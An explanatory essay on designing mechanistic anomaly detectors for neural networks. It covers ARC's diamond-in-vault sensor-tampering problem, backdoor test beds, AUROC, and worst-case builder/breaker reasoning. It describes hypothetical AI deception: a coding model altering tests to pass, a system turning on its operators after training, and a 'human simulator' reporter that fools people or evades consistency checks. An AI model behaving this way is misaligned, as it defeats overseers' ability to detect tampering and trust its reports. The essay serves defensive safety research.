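# Worst-case counterexamples or measured performance: how to design anomaly detectors for neural networks

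## What an anomaly detector for a neural network is asked to do

An anomaly detector for a neural network takes the network and an input and returns a verdict, usually a numerical score, on whether the network is handling that input abnormally. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numerical weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a body of data. Nobody writes the rules that the weights implement, and nobody can yet work them out in full for large networks. People can therefore often confirm that an output is correct without knowing how the network produced it, as Keenan, Leckie and Erfani point out in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026). In their example, an image classifier may output the label "airplane" because of the features of an airplane in the picture, or because of a small checkerboard pattern that someone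 trained it to associate with that label.

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) means detecting that an output arose from a different internal cause than the one behind similar outputs on trusted data. The problem took its present form in 2022, in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, where Paul Christiano described the research programme that he and Mark Xu were pursuing. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting a network to report what its computations already contain.) MAD requires less than a full account of the network. The survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists it among the uses of research into networks' internal workings, and notes that a detector might flag an abnormal mechanism even if nobody can describe what the mechanism does.

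### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond from thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the actuators, so an AI system operates them. The system's core is a predictor, a network that takes recent camera footage and a candidate sequence of actions and predicts the footage that would follow. People rate samples of predicted footage, and the system searches for actions whose predicted footage they would rate well.

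Many of these action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so a person can judge them only by the footage. Footage of a diamond on its pedestal could mean that the diamond is there, that a thief has replaced it with a fake, or that a thief has interfered with the camera. Sensor tampering means making measurements look good without making the measured thing good. In the vault, the detector has to distinguish plans that protect the diamond from plans that involve sensor tampering.

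Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider it sensible but unsatisfactory to install more cameras, perhaps with each watching the others, because extra sensors may fail against a system that executes sufficiently sophisticated plans. An owner who must keep adding sensors to guard the diamond against the security system itself is also in a dangerous position. They look to the predictor instead. If the predictor correctly forecasts what a camera will show after someone has tampered with that camera, some part of the computation behind the forecast must represent the tampering. A detector that examines this computation might find evidence that no camera records.

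*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) also implements the vault in runnable code, as a Python list that at first holds a "Diamond" object. A protector and a robber each execute a few lines of code, and three measurements then return the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber removes the diamond, but all three checks pass because a rock of equal hardness remains and the protector has overwritten the other two measurements to return the expected values. The paper calls this a fake positive. In a real positive, the checks pass because the diamond is present. The paper also gives a more realistic parallel, in which a coding model that is rewarded when its program passes a set of automatic tests may alter the tests and leave the program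 broken.

### The formal statement

Christiano's general version has three ingredients. There is a function f from inputs to real numbers, which combines the network with some property of its output; in the vault, f(x) could be the predicted probability that the diamond will appear safe in situation x. There is a training set D, on which f(x) varies around its mean, E[f]. And there is a new input, x\*. The problem is to determine how much of the deviation

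f(x\*) − E[f]

comes from the reasons that explain the variation on D, and how much comes from new ones.

Some invented numbers may help. Suppose that f averages 0.60 on D, because thieves in the training scenarios sometimes succeed and the predictor forecasts an empty pedestal. A new plan scores 0.99, so the deviation is 0.39. If the computation that tracks a physical diamond from one moment to the next accounts for nearly all of the 0.39, as it does for high scores on D, the plan raises no alarm. If that computation accounts for 0.05, and the remainder comes from a part of the network that models a disabled camera, the detector should flag the plan. The score of 0.99 is the same in both cases. (Contributions inside a real network will rarely add up this neatly, as Christiano acknowledges.)

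"Normal" is defined only by D, which the literature therefore calls the trusted set. In Keenan and colleagues' version, a defender receives the trained weights and a set of examples on which the network is known to behave normally, but no information about how the training went. Roger and colleagues build their trusted set from easy cases, using only 29 templates they wrote for actions that never lead to tampering. Their untrusted examples also draw on 76 harder templates. They suggest that a developer could obtain a similar trusted set by first training a system to imitate people, while its behaviour is still easy to follow, and only afterwards training it to pursue reward. If some tampering still gets into the trusted set, it becomes one of the reasons that explain the variation on D, and a detector that treats everything in D as normal has less basis for flagging tampering later.

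The weak point of the statement is the word "reason". In 2022 the Alignment Research Center had no adequate definition of an explanation for a network's behaviour, and spent much of its effort looking for one. In the meantime it offered an intuition. The image of the diamond ordinarily stays the same from frame to frame because the camera receives light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the image does not change, but this explanation no longer applies because the arrangement of atoms was not stable. Christiano argues that it would not apply even if the fake were accurate to the last atom, since the ordinary explanation covers small disturbances and the swap is a very large one that happens to leave everything looking the same. He suspects that no thief could take the diamond and keep it appearing on camera "for the normal reason",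 and that an action that did preserve the normal reason might as well count as not stealing.

### Unusual inputs and unusual handling

In an interview with Daniel Filan, Xu illustrated traditional anomaly detection with a factory that makes widgets. Its operators cannot define a bad widget but know that the average one is good, so they measure each widget and discard any that are several standard deviations from the mean. The same method, applied directly to a neural network, would flag inputs that do not resemble the training data.

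A detector that looks only at inputs would flag the wrong things. In Xu's example, a network that has learned to add receives two numbers larger than any in its training data. The input is an outlier, but a mechanistic detector should not flag it if the network adds the numbers by the same algorithm as before. A more serious problem is that a network can process an ordinary input in an abnormal way, which a detector that looks only at inputs would miss.

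This distinction affected how Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) designed their experiments in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained language models to answer correctly when the question contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. In the original form of the task, every normal question contained the name Alice, so a detector could succeed by registering that Alice was missing, without detecting how the model reached its answer. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names of each kind and kept the names in the trusted set separate from those in the test set. They also made the trusted questions easy and the test questions hard, so that novelty alone would not identify the abnormal cases. They scored the detectors separately on questions where the faulty rule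 happens to produce the right answer, since the abnormality is not visible in the output.

An abnormal mechanism is not necessarily harmful. Filan described to Xu a system that checks the date every day and behaves well until day 50, when it turns on its operators. If training stops at day 40, the check gives the same result throughout training, and Xu would want a detector to flag the first day the result changes. But a harmless system may also contain a value that never changed in training and changes when the system first encounters the year 2024. The same problem arises in the vault example. If nobody attempted a robbery in the trusted set, a clever, legitimate defence against a robber is a new reason for the diamond to remain on camera, and the detector may flag it just as it would a hacked sensor. A flag is therefore a reason to stop and investigate. The Alignment Research Center suggests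 shutting the system down and retraining it on the flagged case, although Christiano adds that this may not be enough where even a brief shutdown could be catastrophic.

### Backdoors as a test bed

Networks that have learned to deceive people on their own are hard to obtain, so researchers mostly test detectors on networks in which they have planted abnormal behaviour. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour of this kind, and its trigger is the input or condition that sets it off. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave an early demonstration. In its scenario, a customer pays someone else to train a network and accepts the result if it is accurate enough on held-back examples. A malicious trainer can add images with a trigger and false labels to the training data. One network, trained this way to classify American road signs, misclassified a stop sign with a special sticker on it as a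 speed limit sign. Backdoors with triggers such as a yellow Post-it note lowered accuracy on clean images by less than one percentage point, so the customer's check would be unlikely to reveal them.

Christiano points out that this arrangement is practical for studying MAD because two clearly different mechanisms drive the same kind of output, the experimenter knows which inputs contain the trigger, and even very small networks are enough. It also resembles the failure that most worries alignment researchers, in which a system that had behaved well only for strategic reasons would stop doing so when it detected that it had left its training environment. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares the trigger to any clue that the system has left that environment. In this case ordinary training produces the behaviour, rather than an attacker.

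The analogy is limited because, as Johnston and colleagues observe, work on backdoors typically assumes a rare codeword or pattern in the input, whereas anomaly detection is supposed to work without any assumption about where the abnormality comes from. A method that is good at finding checkerboard patterns may therefore be no use in the vault example. Christiano calls backdoors much more artificial than the distinctions he ultimately cares about, and he also proposes tests on behaviour that arises without being planted. For example, a character in a story written by a language model may answer a factual question wrongly because the model lacks the answer, or because the model represents the character as ignorant of it. A detector given many cases of one kind should flag a case of the other as anomalous.

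An anomaly detector may examine a network without any particular input and decide whether it contains a backdoor, or it may run alongside the network and decide whether each incoming input is a trigger. The first task is sometimes impossible in practice. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2022 method by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir for planting a backdoor using a digital signature scheme, a cryptographic tool for proving who sent a message. Anyone with the secret key can change the network's output by slightly altering an input. Even a defender who can read every weight has no computationally feasible way to distinguish the network from a clean one.

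The same four researchers also found a run-time defence, which averages the network's output over many small random changes to the input. It works if the output varies smoothly enough with the input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues study detection at run time because the defender then has the suspicious input to work with as well as the weights. They add that run-time detection is enough when an attacker can modify the network only once, because catching triggers as they arrive is like giving the defender another chance to modify the network afterwards. Every detector in the vault example works at run time.

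### Scores and error rates

Most detectors return a score, and someone must choose a threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. The detection rate is the share of abnormal inputs that score above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of normal inputs that do. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers often use the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector scores a random abnormal input higher than a random normal one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

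Take two invented detectors that score the same five normal and four abnormal inputs.

| | Scores on normal inputs | Scores on abnormal inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 | 5, 6, 8, 9 |
| Detector B | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | 4, 7, 8, 9 |

Detectors A and B each rank the abnormal input higher in 18 of the 20 possible pairs of an abnormal and a normal input, so both have an AUROC of 0.9. But with a threshold that permits no false positives, A catches two of the four abnormal inputs and B catches three. To catch all four, an operator must accept a false positive rate of 20% with A (the normal input that scored 7) and 40% with B (the normal inputs that scored 5 and 6).

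A detector's score depends on the choice of inputs as well as the formula. Roger and colleagues compute AUROC only over cases in which every measurement indicates a diamond, so flagging a visibly empty vault does not improve a detector's score. AUROC also does not depend on how common abnormal inputs are. Fake positives make up 10% of the untrusted training examples in their vault dataset and 40% of the validation examples. That difference alone should not change a detector's expected score, but it does change how many of the alarms are false.

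### Two ways of working

Researchers agree on most of this but disagree about how to make progress. The Alignment Research Center looks for a method that works in the worst case, so when someone proposes a scheme, someone else tries to describe a plausible situation in which it fails. In the Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, such a failure counts against a proposal even though the situation "may or may not come up in practice". *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* instead proposes building detectors without a principled definition of "reasons" and improving them against progressively harder tests on trained networks. It presents this as a complement to the theoretical work, and Christiano welcomed experiments that might yield something usable on realistic networks even if it would not scale indefinitely. But anyone who deploys a detector has to decide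 whether to rely on it because nobody has been able to describe a plausible case that defeats it, or because it has caught enough of the abnormal cases in the networks on which people have tried it, and the two approaches imply different answers.

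## The case for requiring a detector to survive every plausible counterexample

The worst-case standard requires a detector to work in every case that the stated assumptions allow. Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021) defends a standard of this kind for AI training methods in general, which could include a detector. He worries about a system that strategically deceives the people who run it and resists correction. Most ideas for preventing this depend on facts about neural networks, such as what they tend to learn and how they change as they get larger. Christiano wants a method that works however those facts turn out, so he looks for an algorithm for which nobody can tell a plausible story about how it produces such a system.

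Christiano would not ask this of every engineering project. If someone asked whether it should be possible to design a bridge that stays up even in the worst case, he would first ask why it should be. He compares deceptive AI instead to a malicious compressed file that, when opened, makes the computer log every keystroke and send the log to a remote server. He thinks programmers should be able to prevent this regardless of how compression works, because it is so unlike anything that opening a file is supposed to do. A commenter objected that Christiano's original wording made deceptive AI sound exotic, when it is the default result of optimising for almost anything and nobody can yet write code that avoids it. Christiano changed the wording and agreed that the keystroke failure is in some sense the default too. He said people can hope to avoid a failure so clearly different from what they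 want, even in the worst case, though not necessarily easily.

### How builder and breaker take turns

Christiano and colleagues lay the procedure out as a game in their report on the diamond in the vault. The schemes in that report train a "reporter", an extra output on the predictor that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. (An honest reporter would do a detector's job in the vault, since it would reveal any tampering that the predictor had foreseen.) Each round has five steps:

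1. The builder proposes a way of training the reporter, for example on scenes simple enough for people to label with confidence.
2. The breaker describes a test case, including how the predictor works internally and how the people who label the data reason.
3. The builder describes the reporter that training ought to produce in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training might produce instead.
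5. The builder may contest the case by asking for more detail, by finding an inconsistency in it, or by arguing that training would produce the good reporter after all.

If the builder wins the argument at the fifth step, the breaker has to find another test case; otherwise, the builder has to find another scheme. In the report's first round, the bad reporter gives as its answer whatever a person watching the footage would believe. Its answers match an honest reporter's on every training example. The breaker does not have to show that training would produce this reporter, because the builder has given no reason why training would not.

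The breaker is constrained too, because a counterexample counts only if the network understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and has information showing that the answer is wrong. The best evidence that it has this information is that it correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event while answering that the event did not happen. A good test case is a thief swapping the diamond for a fake, rather than a puzzle about whether a recut diamond is still the same diamond. In the discussion after the Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced its report, one author conceded that the team had no precise definition of an unambiguous case. The definitions they had seemed to work better for judging counterexamples than for stating the problem formally.

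A scheme can also fail by requiring too much computation. The builder's proposal must use only a little more computation than training the same system without the safeguard, because developers who used much more would fall behind those who did not.

Usually, neither the builder nor the breaker has to be fully precise. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a mathematician who writes an informal proof, expecting that someone could formalise it. If the builder asks the breaker to make a vague counterexample more precise and the breaker can't, the breaker has probably relied too much on intuition.

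A commenter on *My research methodology* pointed out that computer scientists use the same loop to generate programs automatically, under the name of counterexample-guided synthesis. The goal has the form

there is a scheme d such that, for every plausible world w, d works in w.

Searching for such a d directly is hard because each candidate has to be checked against every world. The loop uses a short list of worlds instead. The builder looks for a d that works in every world on the list, then the breaker looks for a world where that d fails and adds it to the list. Both searches are much simpler than the original one. The automatic version of the loop ends when the computer establishes that no counterexample exists, but a human breaker can run out of ideas while one still exists.

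Suppose a predictor has four parts, A, B, C and D, and a detector can inspect only two of them. The builder proposes inspecting A and B, and the breaker describes a predictor in which tampering leaves a trace only in C and D. The builder switches to A and C, and the breaker describes a case with a trace only in B and D. The builder then tries A and D, which would catch the tampering in both cases, and the breaker describes a third case with a trace only in B and C. The breaker can now make a general argument that whichever two parts the detector inspects, tampering may show only in the other two. No two-part detector can meet the standard unless the builder can defend a further assumption. For instance, if tampering always leaves a trace in at least three parts, inspecting any two is enough.

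### How plausible a failure has to be

Christiano considers a failure story plausible if it doesn't contradict anything he knows about the real world. He tests a story by adding detail, which may expose a contradiction or show that the story depends on something odd that he would be willing to rule out by assumption.

One of Christiano's own stories failed this test at first. It was about "imitative generalization", a proposal to search for a model of the world that people can understand and use to predict the training data. In the story, the best such model simulates physics atom by atom and reads the data directly off the simulated computer that stores it. The model would predict the data perfectly, but people would learn nothing from it about cameras or thieves. The story was inconsistent because a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself.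 Christiano changed it so that the model works at a lower level than people are used to, or is just alien to them, without simulating everything. The revised story still posed the same difficulty for the proposal, and he went back to repairing or replacing it.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who liked the method, asked how Christiano decides when a story is compelling enough to abandon a scheme. Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it is not, which is "a pretty low bar". The writer of a summary for the *Alignment Newsletter* pointed out that a breaker could object to any proposal on the grounds that nobody can fully control what patterns of thought an algorithm will learn. Christiano answered that this is not yet a story. The breaker would have to describe what the network learned, why it did well in training, and why it later does harm. Christiano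 cannot specify a billion parameters individually, so he adds details one at a time until he finds a contradiction or becomes convinced that someone could supply the rest. The summary's writer accepted this but doubted being able to reproduce his judgement about where to stop. This is a practical weakness in the standard, because two competent breakers may disagree about whether a detector has met it.

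Another commenter proposed a scale of five standards, on which Christiano's was the third:

| Standard | When its holder is satisfied with a scheme |
|---|---|
| Naive | There is a story about how the scheme works. |
| Typical case | After a hard search for failures, failure does not seem the most likely outcome. |
| Worst case | After a hard search, nobody can think of a plausible failure. |
| Ordinary paranoia | After a hard search, nobody can think of a logically and physically possible failure. |
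| Security mindset | In addition, there is a written argument that the scheme will not fail, from concrete premises that are each very likely to be true. |

The commenter expected many AI companies to settle for the naive standard and the better ones to reach the typical case. Christiano saw little difference between the worst case and ordinary paranoia. He was content for the most plausible remaining failure to become less and less plausible until it was obviously absurd. The report on the vault uses language closer to ordinary paranoia, since it allows any test case that is logically consistent and physically possible, "regardless of how likely that is". Christiano regarded the security mindset as a later stopping point in the same process. Once a long search has produced no failure story, researchers can ask why none seems possible and try to turn the answer into an argument. He expected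 experiments to replace more and more of the theoretical work by then.

### Assumptions and the two ways to finish

A builder who could add assumptions freely would win every round. Christiano considers adding one only when every known scheme fails and he can think of no other. He then works out the details and implications of the failure stories. If a story conflicts with something he believes about the world, he may state that belief as an assumption and discard the stories that violate it. The assumption becomes part of the result, so anyone relying on the scheme can examine it.

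One commenter thought that alignment researchers were far too reluctant to take this step. The commenter had designed an agent with three safety interlocks to help people keep control of it, and admitted that one could always construct an unlikely story in which they fail. In one such story, the agent wrongly predicts that dismantling its interlocks would leave them intact and increase its output. The commenter proposed to assume that the risk of this error is very low, and to support the assumption with simulations and experiments. A worst-case argument would have to rule the error out, whereas the commenter assumed that it is rare, which only evidence from actual systems could support.

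The search can end in two ways. The builder may find a precise algorithm for which nobody can tell a failure story, and Christiano would then implement it and see how it works. Or the breaker may combine the failure stories about particular schemes into a general account of why no scheme can succeed. Christiano also counts this as a victory, because it would identify what makes the problem hard and might show which assumptions any working method needs. Christiano and colleagues describe this outcome as a test case that defeats every algorithm they can think of and undermines their intuition that a solution ought to exist.

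Theorists who prove impossibility results work in much the same way. A commenter quoted Nancy Lynch on such proofs in distributed computing, the study of many computers working together. She and her colleagues alternated between looking for an algorithm and trying to prove that none exists, switching whenever they got stuck. She warned against working only on the impossibility proof, because the task may turn out to be possible. The same advice would apply to a breaker who has defeated a dozen detectors and begins to suspect that nobody can build one that works.

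### Reasons for starting from the worst case

Christiano's first reason is speed. Thinking of one way in which an algorithm might fail is often easier than finding out how it behaves in practice. Researchers can also spend much of their time on simple or extreme toy cases, since a method that is supposed to work everywhere has to work there. And a method that has survived a very wide range of imagined failures has a good chance of working on future systems, even if nobody can predict what those systems will look like or how soon they will arrive. (Whether toy cases resemble anything that training produces is a separate dispute.)

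Christiano and colleagues also worry that a method that works on systems about as capable as people may stop working soon after systems pass that level, particularly if it relies on people outwitting the system. There may be no clear warning, and if progress is fast there may be no time to develop a replacement.

One commenter doubted the first two reasons. A scheme has to survive all plausible failure stories, and showing that it does seemed to the commenter to require the same understanding of its behaviour that the method was supposed to make unnecessary. The commenter added that the usual problem with toy models is that solutions work on them but fail in practice. Christiano replied that researchers can iterate quickly until they reach a scheme for which failure stories are hard to find, and that they were still a long way from one. He suspected that such a scheme would have the right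 basic shape, but said it was an open question how close it would be to one that works. Researchers could therefore reject bad schemes quickly, but his reply doesn't show how they could accept a good one any faster.

Buck Shlegeris's *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) argues that people have several distinct reasons for assuming the worst and often confuse them. The most important distinction is between facing an opponent and facing bad luck. If a hostile AI system is choosing among possible actions, blocking most of them achieves very little, because the system will look for the few that would get past a team of human checkers. The training process, by contrast, does not search for dangerous networks, so the risk depends on how common they are among the networks it might find. If half of those networks are safe, there is a 50% chance of getting a safe one.

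This limits what a single counterexample can establish about a detector. If a planner searches for actions that the detector will not flag, a breaker who finds a gap has found something the planner may find too. If the counterexample is a network with an unusual internal structure, and nothing pushes training towards that structure, the breaker still has to say something about how often it would arise. The worst-case standard rejects the detector in both cases. In the first case, Shlegeris would want anyone who calls the counterexample far-fetched to show that nothing is searching for the gap, or that the gap does not exist or is too hard to find. In the second, he would accept the objection as the start of an argument about frequencies.

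Several of his other reasons are about how researchers should spend their effort, and do not imply that the worst case is likely. Suppose that the chance of a good outcome, p, is a logistic function of progress on alignment minus the difficulty of the problem. This gives an S-shaped curve with slope p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.01 or 0.99, so a small amount of progress raises p roughly 25 times as much in the middle as at either end. People who think the outcome will probably be good should therefore concentrate on cases somewhat worse than they expect, and pessimists on somewhat better ones. This supports working on hard cases, but not on the hardest, where the curve is nearly flat.

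Shlegeris also considers failures that are individually unlikely, such as a terrorist joining the team that labels an AI system's training data. He guesses that about 100 other failures are equally plausible. For example, if 100 independent failures each had a 0.5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 39%, so it may be worth somebody's time to eliminate them one by one. He credits Ryan Greenblatt with the more general point that people tend to be too optimistic about their plans.

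A commenter on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* adds that the worst case is often much easier to think about than a realistic one, and that the only simpler approach is to assume the problem never arises.

### The comparison with cryptography

Shlegeris's remaining reason is that a solution to the worst case is more general, which he illustrates with cryptography. The inventors of public-key encryption asked how two people could communicate privately if an eavesdropper reads every message, though they did not believe that someone is always listening. A solution that works under this assumption also works in easier conditions, where a less general solution may have been designed that would fail in harder ones. If no solution had existed, they would have learned that people need some other way to keep eavesdroppers out.

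Christiano defends using a method that has no exact definition of failure by pointing to the early history of cryptography. Cryptographers once told stories about how someone might learn something about a secret, and only gradually replaced them with definitions such as semantic security, which roughly means that an encrypted message does not help an eavesdropper learn anything about its contents. He admits that the comparison is imperfect, because a theorist can specify a graph completely and nobody can do that for a story about the world.

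Wei Dai asked why the comparison with cryptography had not made Christiano much more pessimistic, as it had made Dai. Cryptographic proofs have missed real attacks because a proof covers only the attacks that its definitions and assumptions describe. Christiano replied that theorists can usually describe hypothetical attacks on practical systems easily. He expected that people had already done so for the systems Dai had in mind, at least if those systems had received formal scrutiny, and that the engineers had given security a low priority. He proposed SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, as a test. He guessed that its security proof had a material weakness that was already known or that an interested layperson could find with moderate effort.

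Christiano offered this as an expectation and had not worked through the historical cases. He said he might become more pessimistic if he did and found analyses that were wrong in subtle and surprising ways. If he is right about SSH, a system with a proof still needs a breaker to look for attacks outside the proof's model, and so would a detector with a proof.

### Arguing about probability instead

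Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, has proposed a version of the game that does not require the worst case, so a far-fetched counterexample does not automatically defeat a plan. The builder argues that a plan will probably work, and the breaker looks for counterexamples as before. If the builder considers a counterexample improbable, they must state an assumption that makes it so. The players then ask whether the counterexample is plausible enough to make that assumption less certain than they need.

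Demski regards the game as cooperative, because both players are mapping the same set of plans and each is responsible for avoiding a different kind of error. A good breaker looks for a counterexample that eliminates many similar plans at once, and if the breaker can find only technical objections, the plan is probably promising. He also suggests counting how many assumptions can fail before no argument for safety holds. If there are three assumptions and three arguments, each of which depends on a different pair, any one assumption can fail and one argument will still hold. He warns that people could inflate this number by accepting weak arguments.

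One critic replied that the method draws researchers towards strange cases. Each time they accept a speculative danger, they look for a plan that avoids it, and after several rounds they may be exploring a small set of contorted plans, having abandoned a simple one that would have worked. The critic would rather ask under what conditions the danger arises and run experiments to find out. Demski answered that the builder is free to do this, since testing an assumption is a legitimate next move, and the critic then agreed that the complaint was about how people usually play the game. But Demski also admitted to a bias against such experiments, because he does not see how to generalise confidently from today's systems to much more capable ones. So the two still disagreed about how much researchers can learn from measuring existing networks.

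### Christiano's odds and the role of experiments

In 2021 Christiano put the chance of finding an alignment strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%, which he thought high enough to justify trying. But he attributed his optimism largely to "a soup of optimistic intuitions" and named feasibility as one of his biggest concerns. One intuition is that people who work on problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often either solve them or learn why they can't. Another is that modern machine learning rests largely on simple algorithms that look good on paper and keep working at larger scales, so an alignment method might do the same.

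Early work on eliciting latent knowledge did not settle whether he was right. In December 2021 Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress within a year towards either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard. When the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for proposals soon afterwards, it had a counterexample to every strategy its researchers had thought of. A later reviewer of the report admired the method but believed the problem was still open.

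Christiano also saw a good chance, perhaps 50%, that no big theoretical insight was coming and that only empirical work mattered, so he wanted theoretical and empirical work to proceed in parallel. Experiments may reveal problems nobody had thought of, or facts that make alignment easier, and it is better to learn of them early. Research groups also need practice in making methods work on real systems. Even if theorists found a very good algorithm on paper, he expected applied effort to eventually exceed theoretical effort by orders of magnitude.

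Some questions in his programme have only empirical answers. An argument on paper may show that a safe method needs at most a bounded amount more resources than an unsafe one, but it matters a great deal whether it needs 1.01 times as much or 101 times. At best, he expected convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find a plausible failure, rather than a proof of safety. Before anyone used the algorithm where a failure would be catastrophic, he would want them to run it on inputs chosen to make it fail. He would also want them to make the training procedure as bad as the safety argument's assumptions allow, and then test the result extensively.

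## Successive detector proposals and the counterexamples that broke them

Between 2021 and 2025, researchers at the Alignment Research Center considered several ways of detecting sensor tampering and looked for cases that would break them. None of the proposals became a working algorithm. The counterexamples are mostly hypothetical, and some defeat only one way of implementing a proposal.

### Training a reporter to answer questions

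The simplest proposal is to train the reporter on scenes that people can understand, and hope that it also answers honestly about scenes they can't. To construct a counterexample, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor is a Bayes net, a diagram with arrows showing which variables depend on which others. Given the values of some variables, a computer can use the net to calculate the probabilities of the others' values. They suppose that the people who label the training data also reason with a Bayes net, but with different variables.

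A person's net might contain a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's net might have a variable for each point in space that records what is there. An honest reporter, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, finds the points the diamond occupies and reports which of the person's categories they fall into. The bad reporter, which they call the human simulator, answers as a person watching the footage would.

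If the labellers make any mistakes, the human simulator fits the training data better than the direct translator because it reproduces those mistakes. Otherwise, the two disagree only when the predictor's forecast includes tampering that a person would miss, which is what the detector is meant to catch.

One way to repair the scheme is to collect better data by having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and label the results. Suppose the camera has a hundred software weaknesses, and the operator exploits one that an observer doesn't think to check, so the observer sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer now gets this example wrong. But a reporter that checks all hundred weaknesses gets it right using only ideas that people already have, so it will still miss an attack based on physics that nobody knows.

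AI assistants could help people learn more, but this may not be enough, because training a network may be a much more efficient way to acquire some knowledge than anything resembling science. Christiano and colleagues compare a more powerful future version of AlphaFold, a system that predicts how proteins fold, with a system that could also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. Training the second might take far more compute than the builder's computing budget allows. Imitative generalization might avoid the need for this extra compute, but the model it finds may contain nothing that people recognise as a diamond.

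Labels can also come from an experiment designed to expose the tampering. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* points out that this fails if the AI has also tampered with the sensors that record the result or the equipment used to run the experiment.

The labels may not separate the two reporters, so the builder can instead add a term to the training objective that should penalize the human simulator more. Christiano and colleagues tried several such terms.

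| What the training penalises | Why the honest reporter might do better | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It has to define human concepts but does not need a whole model of human reasoning. | If the predictor is large enough, translating from it is more complicated than modelling a person. |
| Computation time | It can reuse what the predictor has already worked out. | Imitating human reasoning may be cheap on the training examples. |
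| Using results from late in the predictor's computation | It can answer once the predictor has worked out that the diamond is gone, without waiting for the footage. | What people will believe may be settled before what will happen. |
| Working with many different predictors | Translation depends on the details of one predictor, while the human simulator needs only its footage. | The simulator can store a description of the right predictor and give nonsense answers for any other. |
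| Inconsistent answers across inputs | Its answers all come from the same model of the world. | The simulator may learn which inconsistencies people look for and remove them. |

The counterexample to penalising late results is a patient robber, who first makes the camera show a diamond permanently and will steal the real one only if nobody can find out. Once the camera has been altered, it is certain that nobody will believe a theft happened, even though the robber may not commit one. A reporter that stops as soon as it can show that the diamond either will be safe or will look safe can therefore answer immediately, while an honest reporter has to wait to learn whether the diamond is stolen.

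Suppose, to illustrate the consistency check, that the vault's system stops a robber 1% of the time and that people believe it tampers with the sensors 1% of the time. The predictor correctly assigns tampering a 49% probability when the system's actions have a certain innocent-looking feature, such as reading one memory location repeatedly. The diamond then looks safe about 50% of the time. A person who sees it looking safe thinks a real defence and tampering equally likely, so the human simulator reports each in about 25% of cases. It almost never reports both, although it would do so in about 6% of cases if the two were independent. The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of cases and a real defence in 1%, which does not conflict with independence in this way.

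People could penalise this odd pattern, but a bad reporter could search for such patterns and adjust its answers. The computation this requires might depend mainly on the human model, in which case it would be less than the computation required to translate from a huge predictor.

The human simulator refutes the claim that correct answers about easy scenes guarantee honest answers about hard ones. It does not show that training would produce a human simulator, and some of the repairs remain open. Christiano and colleagues thought that a clever dataset might still make a penalty on computation time work, and they called their argument against consistency checks "very far from watertight". The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a further idea of testing whether the reporter's internal activity helps another network predict what people will do, since a human simulator's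 probably would. If Christiano and colleagues had to deal with a powerful system at short notice, they would train many reporters in different ways and treat an action as suspect if any of them reported tampering. This fails only if every reporter misses the tampering. A breaker may assume that they all do, but an operator would want to know how likely that is.

### Explaining the outputs on the trusted set

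Christiano and colleagues were most excited about a different approach, based on why a reporter's answers are consistent. An honest reporter's answers are consistent because the predictor's model of the world is consistent, while a human simulator has to search for a consistent story. Over the following year, the Alignment Research Center turned this into explanation-based detection, which does not need a reporter. The detector finds an explanation of why the predictor's outputs look good on the trusted set, then flags any new input that the explanation does not cover.

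Christiano describes a simple version. Suppose the predictor forecasts a safe-looking diamond for N separate reasons, and reason k occurs with probability pₖ on the trusted set. Nobody knows which reasons are bad, but whoever prepared the trusted set may be confident that bad reasons account for less than some small share ε of the good-looking forecasts. Any set of reasons S could then be the full set of good ones if

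sum of pₖ over S ≥ (1 − ε) × (p₁ + … + p_N).

The detector raises an alarm if some set S meets this condition but does not explain the new forecast.

In an invented example, three reasons account for 60%, 39.5% and 0.5% of the good-looking forecasts, and ε is 1%. The first two together account for 99.5%, so they might be the full set of good reasons, and the detector flags any forecast that depends on the third. It passes a forecast that depends on the second reason, because the other two account for only 60.5%, which is below the 99% needed to leave the second out.

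The detector can also raise false alarms on familiar situations. In Christiano's example, ε is one in a billion and a billion equally important kinds of object permanence keep the diamond in view. The detector can leave out any one of them, so it cannot distinguish an ordinary case from tampering. He thinks this is manageable, for instance by making ε smaller. The scheme needs explanations that divide into a limited set of parts. If the detector could build S by picking out individual cases, it could always leave out the new one, so it would flag everything.

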